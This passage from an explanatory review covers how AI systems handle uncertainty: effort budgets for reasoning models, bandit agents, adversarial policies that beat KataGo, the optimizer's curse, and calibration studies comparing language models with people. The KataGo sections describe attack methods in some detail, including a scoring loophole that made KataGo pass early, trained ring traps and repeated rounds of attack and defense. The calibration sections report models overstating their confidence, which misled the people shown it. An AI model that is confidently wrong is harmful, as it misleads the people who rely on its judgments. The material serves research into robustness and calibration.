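As a remedy, Wang and colleagues tested a rule that an agent must attempt every problem once before it takes a second action that counts against its budget on any of them. At the 20% budget, the rule raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 2.60 to 4.10 programming problems out of six, and GLM-5.2's from 2.02 to 2.92. In abstract reasoning, it cut Hy-3's score from 1.22 to 0.48. A second version also limited repeated checks of an unchanged answer. At least one of the two versions beat the model's own allocation in six of nine comparisons, and both helped every model in programming. Wang and colleagues suggest that programming benefits because compiling and testing a program quickly shows whether more work will help, while a brief attempt at a mathematics problem may show little.

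Several groups train models to control their effort instead. SelfBudgeter, as Al Nazi and Roy Dipta describe it, trains a model to state a token budget before it starts reasoning. The budget covers one problem, so the model doesn't have to decide whether that problem is worth attempting. De Sabbata and colleagues have applied rational metareasoning, Russell and Wefald's approach to valuing computations, to language models. ROI-Reasoning, by Zhao, Qi and Sun, is closer to an exam because it trains models to solve or skip each problem under one token limit for the whole set. According to Fan and colleagues, it keeps the problems in a fixed order, so a model can learn to skip a bad problem but not to look for the best one first.

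A price on tokens can link the two kinds of decision. Wan and colleagues use such a price in a system called CLEAR, which relies on a separate model to estimate how much a query would gain from more computation. In the earlier example, 1,000 more tokens were worth 1 point on the unfinished question and 2 points on the untouched one. At a price of 1.5 points per 1,000 tokens, the model would stop work on the first and start the second without comparing them. With a larger budget, the price might fall to 0.8, and the model would work on both. A reasoning model that already adjusts its effort within a problem could then respond to the price alone, but it would still need a sound estimate of what the next 1,000 tokens will achieve. If it puts the gain on the unfinished question at 20 percentage points instead of 10, it expects 2 points from continuing, and at a price of 1.5 it keeps working on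 that question when it should move to the other.

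## Tests of agents trained on one narrow goal

Language models learn from text, human ratings and many kinds of reward, so it is hard to say how uncertain they should ideally be. This is easier to determine for an agent whose training rewarded only one thing. For some simple tasks, researchers can calculate how a perfect reasoner would act and compare the agent's actions with those step by step.

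### Gambling agents that keep track of their evidence

A two-armed bandit is a repeated choice between two slot machines whose payoff rates are unknown. With each pull, the player can earn money and also learns something about that machine's payoff rate.

Suppose a player has two pulls left. The player knows that machine A pays 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise pays nothing. Nobody has tried machine B, which also pays 1 or nothing, and every payoff rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The next pull is worth 0.5 on either machine, and pulling A twice earns 1 on average. If the player tries B first and wins, B's expected payoff rises to 2/3 and the player stays with it. If B loses, the player switches to A. Trying B first therefore earns 0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 1.08 on average, so B is the better first choice because its payoff rate is unknown.

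To exploit this, an agent has to remember how much evidence it has seen as well as the average payoff. After one win and one loss on B, the best estimate of its payoff rate is 0.5, and another win raises it to 0.6. After ten wins and ten losses, the estimate is also 0.5, but another win raises it only to 0.52.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues trained recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, on four bandit tasks and ten prediction tasks. Each episode lasted 20 steps and began with new payoff rates drawn from a fixed distribution. The weights stayed fixed during an episode, so the network could adapt only through its memory. In the bandit tasks, the training signal was the reward earned.

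The trained agents earned almost exactly as much as an ideal Bayesian player, which starts from the true distribution of payoff rates, updates it correctly after every pull, and chooses the machine with the best long-run prospects. In the prediction tasks, the networks' probabilities also nearly matched the ideal ones. In the example episodes Mikulik and colleagues show, the match lasted for 30 steps, although the training episodes were only 20 steps long.

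The researchers also looked inside the networks. The ideal player needs only a tally of wins and losses for each machine. A second, small network could translate a trained agent's memory into these tallies and recover the right outputs. Translation in the other direction was less reliable, probably because the trained agents also store irrelevant details. For instance, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads call for the same prediction but may leave different memories. In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had memories that matched the tallies fairly closely, so the agents' behavior is better evidence than their memory alone.

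The result follows almost by definition. Training raises the agent's average reward over all the machines in the distribution, and a Bayesian player whose prior is that distribution gets the highest possible average. If the network can represent that player's policy and training converges, the agent learns to track uncertainty because doing so increases its reward. Mikulik and colleagues point out that either condition may fail in more complex tasks.

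This argument does not cover machines from outside the training distribution. If every training machine paid between 40% and 60% of the time, an ideal player with that prior would never estimate a rate below 40%, even after a hundred losses in a row. A trained network might behave differently, but its training did not reward doing so. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes the general problem that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if the uncertainty were known, whereas people tend to avoid unknown odds. In tests on basic decision problems, the paper's proposed changes to training made agents sensitive to their own lack of knowledge.

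### What KataGo's win rate predicts

Go is too large for anyone to compute ideal play, so researchers have to find an agent's errors by experiment. Two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid, enclose territory, and capture a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. David Wu's KataGo, published in 2019, is the strongest open-source Go program.

KataGo's neural network has two main outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value head estimates the chance of winning from the current position. A tree search uses both to explore lines of play, and the number of visits measures how much it searches. KataGo learned by playing against itself, training the value head to predict whether it would win.

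The estimate is thus the probability of winning if both sides continue as KataGo would, and it can mislead when the players are different. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favor. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that an AI evaluation gave him a 99% chance at the start of the last game because of the handicap. If that had been his real chance in all three games, the probability of his losing at least one would have been only about 3%. The evaluation may be right for two programs and still too high for a person who has to play the next two hundred moves himself.

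### Opponents trained to beat it

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each program started from random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. During its search it could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it could not access the network's weights. It began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones and deeper search once it was winning often enough.

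The first opponent exploited a loophole in the scoring. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. Wang and colleagues closed the loophole with a hand-written rule about passing and trained another opponent, which won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits a move. They consider KataGo superhuman from 128 visits. Amateurs easily beat this second opponent, which took about 14% as much computation to train as KataGo.

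The adversary wins by setting a trap. On the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, team member Kellin Pelrine, an expert player, analyzes one game. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% by move 9. The adversary sacrificed a small group in one corner, and KataGo surrounded it with a chain of stones that closed into a ring. From move 74, the adversary slowly encircled the ring from outside. At any time before move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves that a person with a few months' experience might find.

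In another game on the site, with KataGo at 4,096 visits, its estimate of its own chances jumped back and forth shortly before the capture:

| Move | KataGo's estimate that it would win |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | under 1% |
| 254 | over 99% |
| 266 | under 1% |
| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | under 1% |

The opponent captured the group on move 273 and won by 140.5 points. KataGo's average Brier score over these six moves was about 0.46, while a constant estimate of 50% would have scored 0.25. These were the most extreme moments of the game, so the average overstates KataGo's error over the whole game, but its estimates were highly confident at all six. The swings happened during a ko fight, in which the players take turns capturing a single stone and must play elsewhere in between. A ko can change who is ahead from one move to the next, but the opponent's estimates moved much more slowly and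 were less confident.

Such swings occurred in only some of the games. Wang and colleagues describe how, more often, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game and collapsed just before the capture, often only one move earlier. In several positions, KataGo still predicted a win when the group could no longer be saved.

### Why a billion visits were not enough

More search helped somewhat but did not solve the problem, which suggests that KataGo was not merely searching too little. The opponent's win rate fell to 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, in 50 games at each setting. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The project's website also lists five games with positions in which KataGo still missed the right move after a billion visits.

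KataGo's search relies on the network whose errors it is supposed to correct. The policy head directs visits towards moves to which it assigns high probability, and the value head evaluates most of the positions where a line of play stops. If both are wrong about the ring, the search will give few visits to the moves that save it, and the value estimates for those moves will show no benefit. The search finds the error reliably only when it reads as far as the capture. This weakness is similar to that of an agent that is certain an option is worth exactly 4 and so has no reason to check it.

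KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), a page of release notes, lists an optional cache that works around this for people who use KataGo to study games. The cache stores search results from deep in a line of play. The user must first step forward through the line until KataGo finds a move it had missed. When the user then steps back, KataGo is far more likely to find that move from the earlier position.

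Wu suggested that programs like KataGo have trouble evaluating groups that loop around and connect to themselves, and that such groups are normally very rare. In self-play, neither player attacks these groups, so the error doesn't lose games and training doesn't correct it. The bandit agents had to track uncertainty to earn more, but KataGo could win against itself without learning when its evaluations of these groups were unreliable.

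### Three defenses and the years since

Wu began retraining KataGo in December 2022. He started a small share of its self-play games from hand-written ring positions, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested the retrained KataGo in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The original opponent no longer won any games, but after they trained it further, it learned to build larger, oblong rings and beat the May 2024 version of KataGo in most games.

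They also ran nine rounds of training in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker and the attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. Each new version of KataGo beat nearly all the earlier attacks but remained vulnerable to the next. In a third experiment, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighborhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Wu had proposed that the convolutional design leads the program to learn a local rule for whether a group is alive, and that this rule fails for large groups. If that were the whole explanation, the transformer should have been safe.

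| Defense | Games won by a newly trained opponent at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| KataGo's own retraining, May 2024 version | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% |
| Vision transformer instead of convolutional network | 78% |

All three winning opponents used rings. With less search, the transformer also lost 2.5% of games to the original opponent, which had not been trained against it. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the convolutional design is not the cause of the weakness and that self-play is a likely remaining candidate, but they don't rule out that a deeper transformer or another design would solve the problem.

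The retrained KataGo also had a weakness unrelated to rings. Another opponent got the December 2023 version to give away two stones for nothing, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well against deeper search. A comment in the online discussion *Beyond the board* explains that the exact repetition rule almost never affects the best move, and that the network's outputs hardly change when the rule does. As with the rings, KataGo had learned to ignore a feature that almost never mattered in its training games.

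A network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers has done better than either pure design, though on an easier test. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. On 24 recorded games from Wang and colleagues' attack, the mixed network lowered the attack's probability of success from 70% to 24%. After retraining, KataGo stopped the known attack but then lost to a new one, so results on recorded games are weak evidence of how the mixed network would do against an opponent trained to beat it.

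KataGo has kept improving. Its public training run added a large new network in April 2026, and the May 2026 release notes announce experimental support for training transformers. Nobody appears to have published a test of these newer versions against freshly trained opponents, so it is unknown whether the weakness remains. Shin's victory doesn't settle the question, because reports say he won the deciding game through quiet territorial play rather than a trap.

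### The optimizer's curse

An opponent that searches for KataGo's errors makes them far more harmful than they would be in ordinary play. Picking the option with the highest estimated value can do similar harm without any opponent. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a person who picks this way should expect the chosen option to turn out worse than estimated, even if no single estimate is biased, because the option with the highest estimate tends to be one whose value was overestimated.

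If every option is worth 0 and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85 among 3 options, 1.54 among 10, and 2.51 among 100. An agent that considers more options therefore becomes more overconfident about its choice, even though it judges each option just as accurately.

The effect is weaker when the options differ in true value, because the winner is then more often the best option and not just the luckiest. In a correction to that paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) revised some of their simulated figures, but the disappointment still shrank as the true values moved further apart.

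The usual remedy, which Muehlhauser (2011), in *The optimizer's curse and how to beat it*, also recommends, is to combine each estimate with a prior and choose by the result. If true values vary around 0 with variance τ² and the error has variance σ², the corrected estimate is

estimate × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

When the true values and the errors both have variance 1, the highest of 10 estimates averages 2.18 and the true value of that option averages 1.09, so halving the estimate gives the right value on average. The correction doesn't change which option wins if all the errors are equally large, but it can if they differ. For example, if τ, the standard deviation of the true values, is 1, an estimate of 3 with an error of standard deviation 3 shrinks to 0.3, while an estimate of 2 with an error of standard deviation 0.5 shrinks only to 1.6. The agent may not know τ. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026),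 a post on a statistics blog, mentions that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This approach can estimate τ from the options themselves.

In reinforcement learning, the curse can feed on itself. Q-learning, a common method, estimates the total reward Q to expect from each action in each situation. After taking an action and receiving a reward r, the agent moves its estimate towards

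r + γ × (highest Q in the next situation),

where γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. The highest Q is a maximum over noisy estimates, so it is too high on average, and the agent copies part of the excess into the situation before. Suppose every situation has ten actions truly worth 0, the errors are as above, and γ is 0.9. If the noise never averages out, the overestimate b settles where b = 0.9 × (b + 1.54), which is 13.9. Real agents usually do better, because an agent that tries an overrated action gets less than it expected and lowers the estimate.

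Double Q-learning reduces the bias by keeping two sets of estimates, one to choose the action and the other to value it. If their errors are independent, the second set doesn't tend to overvalue the action the first selected. However, the method underestimates the highest value somewhat. With two actions truly worth 1 and 0 and errors of standard deviation 1, the ordinary maximum averages 1.20. The double estimate averages 0.76, because the first set picks the worse action 24% of the time. Some other methods go further and deliberately use the lower of two estimates.

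KataGo avoids the feedback because its value head learns from the results of finished games, not from its own later estimates. But it still chooses moves that look good to the network, and an opponent can lead it to positions where the network's errors are largest. None of the corrections would help much there, because they assume errors that vary at random from one estimate to another. KataGo consistently overrates rings of stones, and a second network trained on the same kind of games would probably overrate them too.

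### How much a discovered weakness proves

A single reliable attack proves that KataGo's confidence can be badly wrong at a superhuman level of play. The attack's success rate doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary games, because the attacker creates the position on purpose. If rings decided one ordinary game in 100,000, KataGo's calibration over ordinary games would look almost perfect, and an attacker could still win 97 games in 100. Calibration over ordinary games is the relevant measure for someone who uses KataGo to analyze them, but someone betting on it against a hostile player needs to know the attacker's win rate.

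Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish how common such weaknesses are, and that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. There is some evidence that the problem extends beyond KataGo's code. Timbers and colleagues independently trained an opponent that won 65% of games against a copy of AlphaZero, a related program, at 800 visits. Pelrine learned the ring trap from game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked bot on an online server. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones. But all these programs learned Go in much the same way, so the results provide little evidence about agents trained by other methods.

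A failed attack proves even less, because a different attack may succeed. One of Tseng and colleagues' attackers won only 4% of games against the version of KataGo from their ninth round when it used 4,096 visits. Another attacker won 42% of games against the same version, even though it searched sixteen times as much. A researcher who had tried only the first attacker might have called that version safe. Similarly, people had used KataGo for about three years before Wang and colleagues' work, and as far as they knew, nobody had exploited the ring weakness.

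Human experts make confident mistakes too. Shin resigned his first game against KataGo after a critical error in one corner, though his estimated chance of winning had briefly passed 99% (International Business Times, *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*). Unlike a slip under pressure, KataGo's error in the ring trap recurs game after game, and a beginner can see it.

Human experts may also have blind spots of this kind, but nobody has searched for them in the same way. An attacker can play any number of games against a frozen copy of KataGo, which never learns from a defeat. No professional could play that many games, and one who lost to a strange trap would study it before the next game. Shin spent months studying KataGo before their match. Tseng and colleagues suggest giving Go programs a similar ability to adapt, with defenses that update the program while an attacker is still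 learning to beat it.

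## Calibration studies that compare language models with people

Psychologists have studied confidence for about fifty years, usually by asking people a question and then asking how likely their answer is to be right. Most groups are overconfident on average. Their confidence is well above their accuracy on hard questions, but on easy ones they are often right more frequently than they expect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) traces this hard-easy effect to a 1977 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff.

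Weather forecasters do much better. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that American forecasters' probabilities of rain closely matched how often it rained. Forecasters learn the next day whether it rained, and they get this feedback thousands of times over a career. Superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, also see their predictions scored. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. This result is about discrimination rather than calibration, but it shows how much human performance varies. A model may be better calibrated than an untrained volunteer and still much worse than a weather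 forecaster.

### Eleven models on six sets of questions

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models: five that their makers market as reasoning models and six "chat" models. They registered their main analyses in advance, so they could not choose a favorable method after seeing the results. On multiple-choice questions, each model gave a probability for every option, and its confidence was the probability of the option it chose.

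On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Weighting each set's results by its number of questions gives lower figures, about 81% and 72%, but the same gap of 9 percentage points. The gap varies widely between sets, as these averages over the 11 models show.

| Question set | Task | Average confidence | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 91% | 96% |
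| SAT-EN | Questions about a reading passage | 82% | 94% |
| BoolQ | True-or-false general knowledge | 92% | 82% |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school exam | 84% | 59% |
| LifeEval | Predicting a person's age at death | 61% | 53% |
| HaluEval | Rating supplied answers, about half of them false | 69% | 52% |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest. But the sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the same type of question. A typical question describes an American man who has lived at least 25 years. The model guesses his age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 5 years of the truth. Other versions change the sex, the minimum age and the margin, which can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years.

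The researchers calculate the true probability from official American life tables. For each age within the margin, they multiply the chance of living to that age by the chance of dying at it, then add the results. Suppose half the men who reach 25 live to 80, and 6% of those die before turning 81. Age 80 then contributes 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03. A guess of 80 with a 5-year margin covers the 11 ages from 75 to 85, so if each contributed 0.03, the true probability would be 0.33. The researchers can therefore check the stated confidence on a single question, whereas most tests can only compare confidence with accuracy over many questions.

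With a margin of 1 year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

The models were about equally good at guessing ages. Their guesses had an average true probability between 48% and 55%, compared with 57% for the best possible guesses. They differed mainly in their stated confidence, with an average ECE of 0.037 for reasoning models and 0.150 for chat models. Michael and colleagues also measured how fast each model's overconfidence rose with difficulty. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, and a slope of 1 means confidence doesn't change with difficulty. The slope averaged 0.17 for reasoning models and 0.73 for chat models. For Claude Haiku 3 it was 0.996, so the model's confidence averaged about 80% almost regardless of difficulty.

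Some models may have done well because they remembered the life tables. Another language model judged that more than 70% of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and half of those from OpenAI's o3, used specific figures from the tables. Knowing the tables is a legitimate way to answer, but it makes LifeEval a weaker test of how models handle ignorance. Among responses with no sign of such knowledge, the average ECE was 0.044 for reasoning models and 0.133 for chat models. Those three reasoning models had only 35 to 45 such responses each. Claude Sonnet 3.7 provides better evidence because it had 692, with an ECE of 0.037.

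### How a calibrated agent can show the hard-easy effect

The hard-easy effect can appear even when an agent is perfectly calibrated. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy for an agent and half are hard, and it gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. The agent can't tell for certain which are which, but its impression of each question's difficulty is correct 75% of the time.

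If a question seems easy, the agent's chance of being right is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 80%. If it seems hard, the chance is 60%. The agent states these probabilities, so it is calibrated. An examiner who sorts the questions by true difficulty gets these results.

| Questions | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 60% = 75% | 90% |
| Hard | 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 60% = 65% | 50% |

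The agent looks underconfident by 15 points on easy questions and overconfident by 15 points on hard ones. Its confidence varies less than its accuracy because it judges difficulty imperfectly. Michael and colleagues think the simplest explanation of the effect in people is this kind of statistical artifact, a form of regression to the mean, and they extend that explanation to models.

The two errors in the example cancel, so this kind of noise does not produce overconfidence on average, and the 9-point gap must have another cause. Michael and colleagues attribute it partly to the large number of hard questions in their tests and partly to gaps in the models' knowledge that the models can't detect.

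The artifact is also a less convincing explanation for the LifeEval results, because each question states the allowed margin of error, and a margin of 1 year indicates a hard task. The chat models' slope of 0.73 therefore suggests that they made little use of information in the question, which is a worse failing than a noisy estimate of difficulty.

### People and models on the same questions

Michael and colleagues compared their models with earlier findings about people. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models and people the same questions. To get questions whose answers the models were unlikely to have read in training, they used a program that combined facts from Wikidata, a public database, using rules of logic. For example, if a writer is in Kyoto and Kyoto is in Japan, the program derives that the writer is in Japan.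 The program produced 10,000 yes-or-no questions for five models.

The main human sample consisted of 545 online participants. Each answered ten questions from a subset of 2,000 that the researchers had checked for ambiguity, and could win a bonus under a rule that, like the Brier score, rewards people for reporting their confidence honestly. A computer drew a random number X between 0 and 1 for one of the questions. If X was below the participant's stated confidence, the participant won the bonus if the answer was right. Otherwise, the participant won it with probability X. For example, if X is 0.8, someone who is 70% sure but claims 90% has a 70% chance of the bonus, whereas reporting 70% would have given them an 80% chance.

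The table gives the results for the 2,000 shared questions.

| | Right answers | Average confidence | Overconfidence in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 70% | 4 |
| o1 | 81% | 96% | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 62% | 85% | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 94% | 26 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 62% | 95% | 33 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 95% | 60 |

Across all 10,000 questions, the models overestimated their accuracy by roughly 20 to 60 percentage points. GPT-3.5 did worse than random guessing between the two answers, so ignorance alone can't explain its score. It may have tended to favour the wrong answer.

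The human figures leave out 43 participants who stated confidence below 50% on at least half of their questions. Confidence that low makes little sense when there are only two possible answers, because it implies that the other answer is more likely. With these participants included, people's overconfidence falls to about 1 point.

People and models were wrong about equally often when they claimed to be certain. People who stated 100% confidence were right 81% of the time, and the fitted line for GPT-4o predicts 80%. For each 10-point fall in stated confidence, people's accuracy fell by about 5 points and GPT-4o's by 26, so at 90% confidence people were right about 76% of the time and GPT-4o about 54%. As stated confidence fell, people became less overconfident, while every model except Llama 3.2 became more overconfident. At 50% confidence, people were slightly underconfident and were right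 54% of the time.

Sun and colleagues interpret this as a strong Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves most. They suggest that a person who sees a Roman emperor's name may realize they know little Roman history, while a model has no comparable way to notice gaps in its training.

But the steep line also means that small differences in GPT-4o's confidence went with large differences in accuracy. The model expressed most of its doubt within a narrow range near the top of the scale. The published figures imply a correlation between confidence and correctness of about 0.26 for GPT-4o and o1, and about 0.2 for people. By this rough measure, the two models separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as people did. Taken literally, though, the models' percentages were much more misleading than people's. In a second experiment, seeing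 those percentages along with the models' answers more than doubled people's overconfidence.

### Judging a finished task

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people and chatbots use the experience of taking a test as evidence of how well they did. In three of its five studies, participants estimated their total score before the main task, completed the task without feedback, and then estimated their score again.

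One task was to identify 20 quick sketches. Another had 22 trivia questions that were hard to look up, and the last had 30 questions about life at an unnamed university. Each error in the table is the average distance between participants' estimated and actual scores. Each repeated run of a model counts as a participant.

| Task | Participant | Actual score | Estimate before → after | Error before → after |
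|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 12.4 | 13.1 → 12.9 | 2.95 → 2.36 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 → 16.1 | 1.47 → 3.67 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 → 14.4 | 9.10 → 13.47 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.5 | 11.2 → 9.7 | 3.51 → 3.72 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 → 17.2 | 3.39 → 3.42 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 → 16.5 | 4.94 → 6.65 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 → 15.1 | 2.15 → 1.44 |
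| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 → 13.7 | 2.50 → 2.07 |
| 30 university questions | People | 15.5 | 18.0 → 16.7 | 4.84 → 4.28 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 → 22.9 | 6.39 → 6.62 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 → 20.2 | 1.57 → 3.58 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.3 | 18.9 → 20.3 | 1.08 → 1.50 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.1 | 18.0 → 17.5 | 3.98 → 3.64 |

The sketches produced the clearest difference. Gemini identified fewer than one in 20, yet afterwards it raised its estimate of its score from 10 to more than 14. The university's press release, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (Bittel), reports that only people appeared able to adjust their expectations after the task. The published results are more mixed, since both Claude models' estimates improved after the trivia questions and people's did not.

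The direction of the changes suggests that an improved estimate may not reflect learning. Sonnet raised its estimate both times, which made it more accurate when it had started too low and less accurate when it had started nearly right. People lowered their average estimate in all three tasks, and on the trivia questions this moved it further from the truth. A habit of becoming more confident or more modest after a test could produce much of this pattern. The sketch task provides better evidence that people learned. People's average estimate moved by only about 0.2 sketches, but the typical person's error fell by 0.6, so many must have corrected their estimates in different directions.

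In the other two studies, people and chatbots predicted American football games and Academy Awards. Neither group was consistently better calibrated. Gemini's average estimate of its own score on the awards was exactly right, at 6.13 out of 9. But all 15 runs used the same nine awards, so Gemini could easily have looked overconfident if two awards had gone to other nominees.

### Are weaker models more overconfident?

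Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, argue that less capable models overrate themselves more. They asked each of four models 6,000 questions from four benchmarks, with extended reasoning on.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5% | 0.185 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0% | 0.122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9% | 0.272 |
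| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7% | 0.726 |

The argument depends heavily on Kimi K2, whose score is suspicious. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks one of four endings for a passage, Kimi K2 got about 99 of 1,500 questions right (6.6%), while random guessing would get about 375. A model that lacked the knowledge would not do so much worse than chance. More likely, the scoring program failed to find or read many of Kimi K2's answers, perhaps because of their format or because the replies stopped too early. Ghosh and Panday do not discuss this possibility.

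The confidence data also contain errors. The paper reports an average confidence of 86 for Claude Haiku 4.5, with a standard deviation of 41, but scores between 0 and 100 with that average can't have a standard deviation above √(86 × 14), or about 35. The paper cites the 41 as evidence that the model adjusts its confidence to difficulty. The standard deviation for Gemini 2.5 Pro is also impossible, so some recorded scores were probably outside the scale.

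The proposed pattern doesn't hold for the three models other than Kimi K2. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate, yet it was overconfident by 19 points, compared with 11 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Sun and colleagues' results support the pattern better, but they have a simple explanation. Their five models had similar average confidence on the full set of questions, between 86% and 95%, while their accuracy ranged from 35% to 73%. If models report nearly the same confidence regardless of how accurate they are, the least accurate one will usually be the most overconfident. This is a real failure of self-assessment, but all the models share it, and it is only easier to see in the weak ones.

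### Forecasting contests

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies. Kalai and colleagues tested newer models in late 2025 and found that they still answered too often when mistakes carried a penalty, but didn't compare them with people. More recent comparisons with people come from forecasting contests, where models can't have memorized the answers because the events haven't happened yet.

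In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that people were still ahead of AI systems and projected that the systems could pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In the platform's spring tournament, ten professionals and a team of the best AI systems forecast the same 99 questions. Metaculus combined the forecasts on each side and gave the AI team a score of −1.25, where 0 means equal performance. The 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the result does not establish which side was better. The AI team had scored −20.03 a year earlier, so the gap had narrowed. Individually, nine of the ten professionals ranked above every AI system.

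According to Hindustan Times, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on September 5, 2026, and other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AI systems took the top two places. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such tournament results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests. A forecaster who works with one of the competing companies wrote it before that win.

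ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has produced similar results. The institute concluded in July 2026 that the best AI systems had probably matched superforecasters. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a company blog post, notes that the superforecasters' median still ranked first, with several AI systems inside its confidence interval. The human panel had last made forecasts in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison depends on how well the benchmark adjusts for question difficulty.

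Winning a forecasting contest does not prove good calibration, because the scores also depend on discrimination, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. An overconfident forecaster can beat a calibrated one who discriminates less well. *Tetlock Among the Machines* reports that AI forecasters are still sometimes too confident in their reasoning.

One earlier claim of superhuman forecasting depended on recalibration. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a language model had a Brier score of 0.0999 on 177 past Metaculus questions, worse than the human crowd's 0.0952. The model beat the crowd, with a score of 0.0934, only after Platt scaling, which adjusts probabilities to fit known outcomes. The crowd's forecasts did not get this adjustment. The result also did not replicate on another set of questions, and in tests on past events the model may have access to information from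 after the forecast date.

The strongest AI forecasters search the news, run several models and combine the results, so their record is weak evidence of how well a chatbot forecasts when it gives a single percentage. Their developers can also rerun them on past events with different instructions and see which changes would have helped, which provides rapid feedback somewhat like that of weather forecasters. Skill at these questions may not carry over to others. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts believe AI systems remain worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash.

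### Why the comparisons disagree

Whether people or language models look better can depend on the task. Judged only on SAT-EN, Michael and colleagues' models would seem underconfident, but judged only on LSAT-AR, they would seem overconfident. Discrimination also varies by task. In Cash and colleagues' studies, people's confidence in their guesses about sketches had an AUROC of 0.79, slightly above the two models' 0.76 and 0.74. On the trivia questions, people's AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, and the models' ranged from 0.48 to 0.65. People can tell from an unclear drawing that their guess is doubtful, but a question about an obscure statistic may give no such sign.

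Measured confidence also depends on how researchers ask for it. Cash and colleagues required participants to rate their confidence in each of 22 trivia answers between 50% and 100%, which implies an expected total of at least 11 right answers. When asked for the total itself, the same people estimated 9.7 on average. Their estimates of the total were underconfident, but the per-question scale could not record expectations that low.

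A model's stated confidence also depends on how it is prompted. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found that telling a model to answer as an expert or a layperson changed its stated confidence in stereotyped ways without changing its accuracy. Asking for confidence first and for the answer separately reduced overconfidence and made the models respond to difficulty more as people do.

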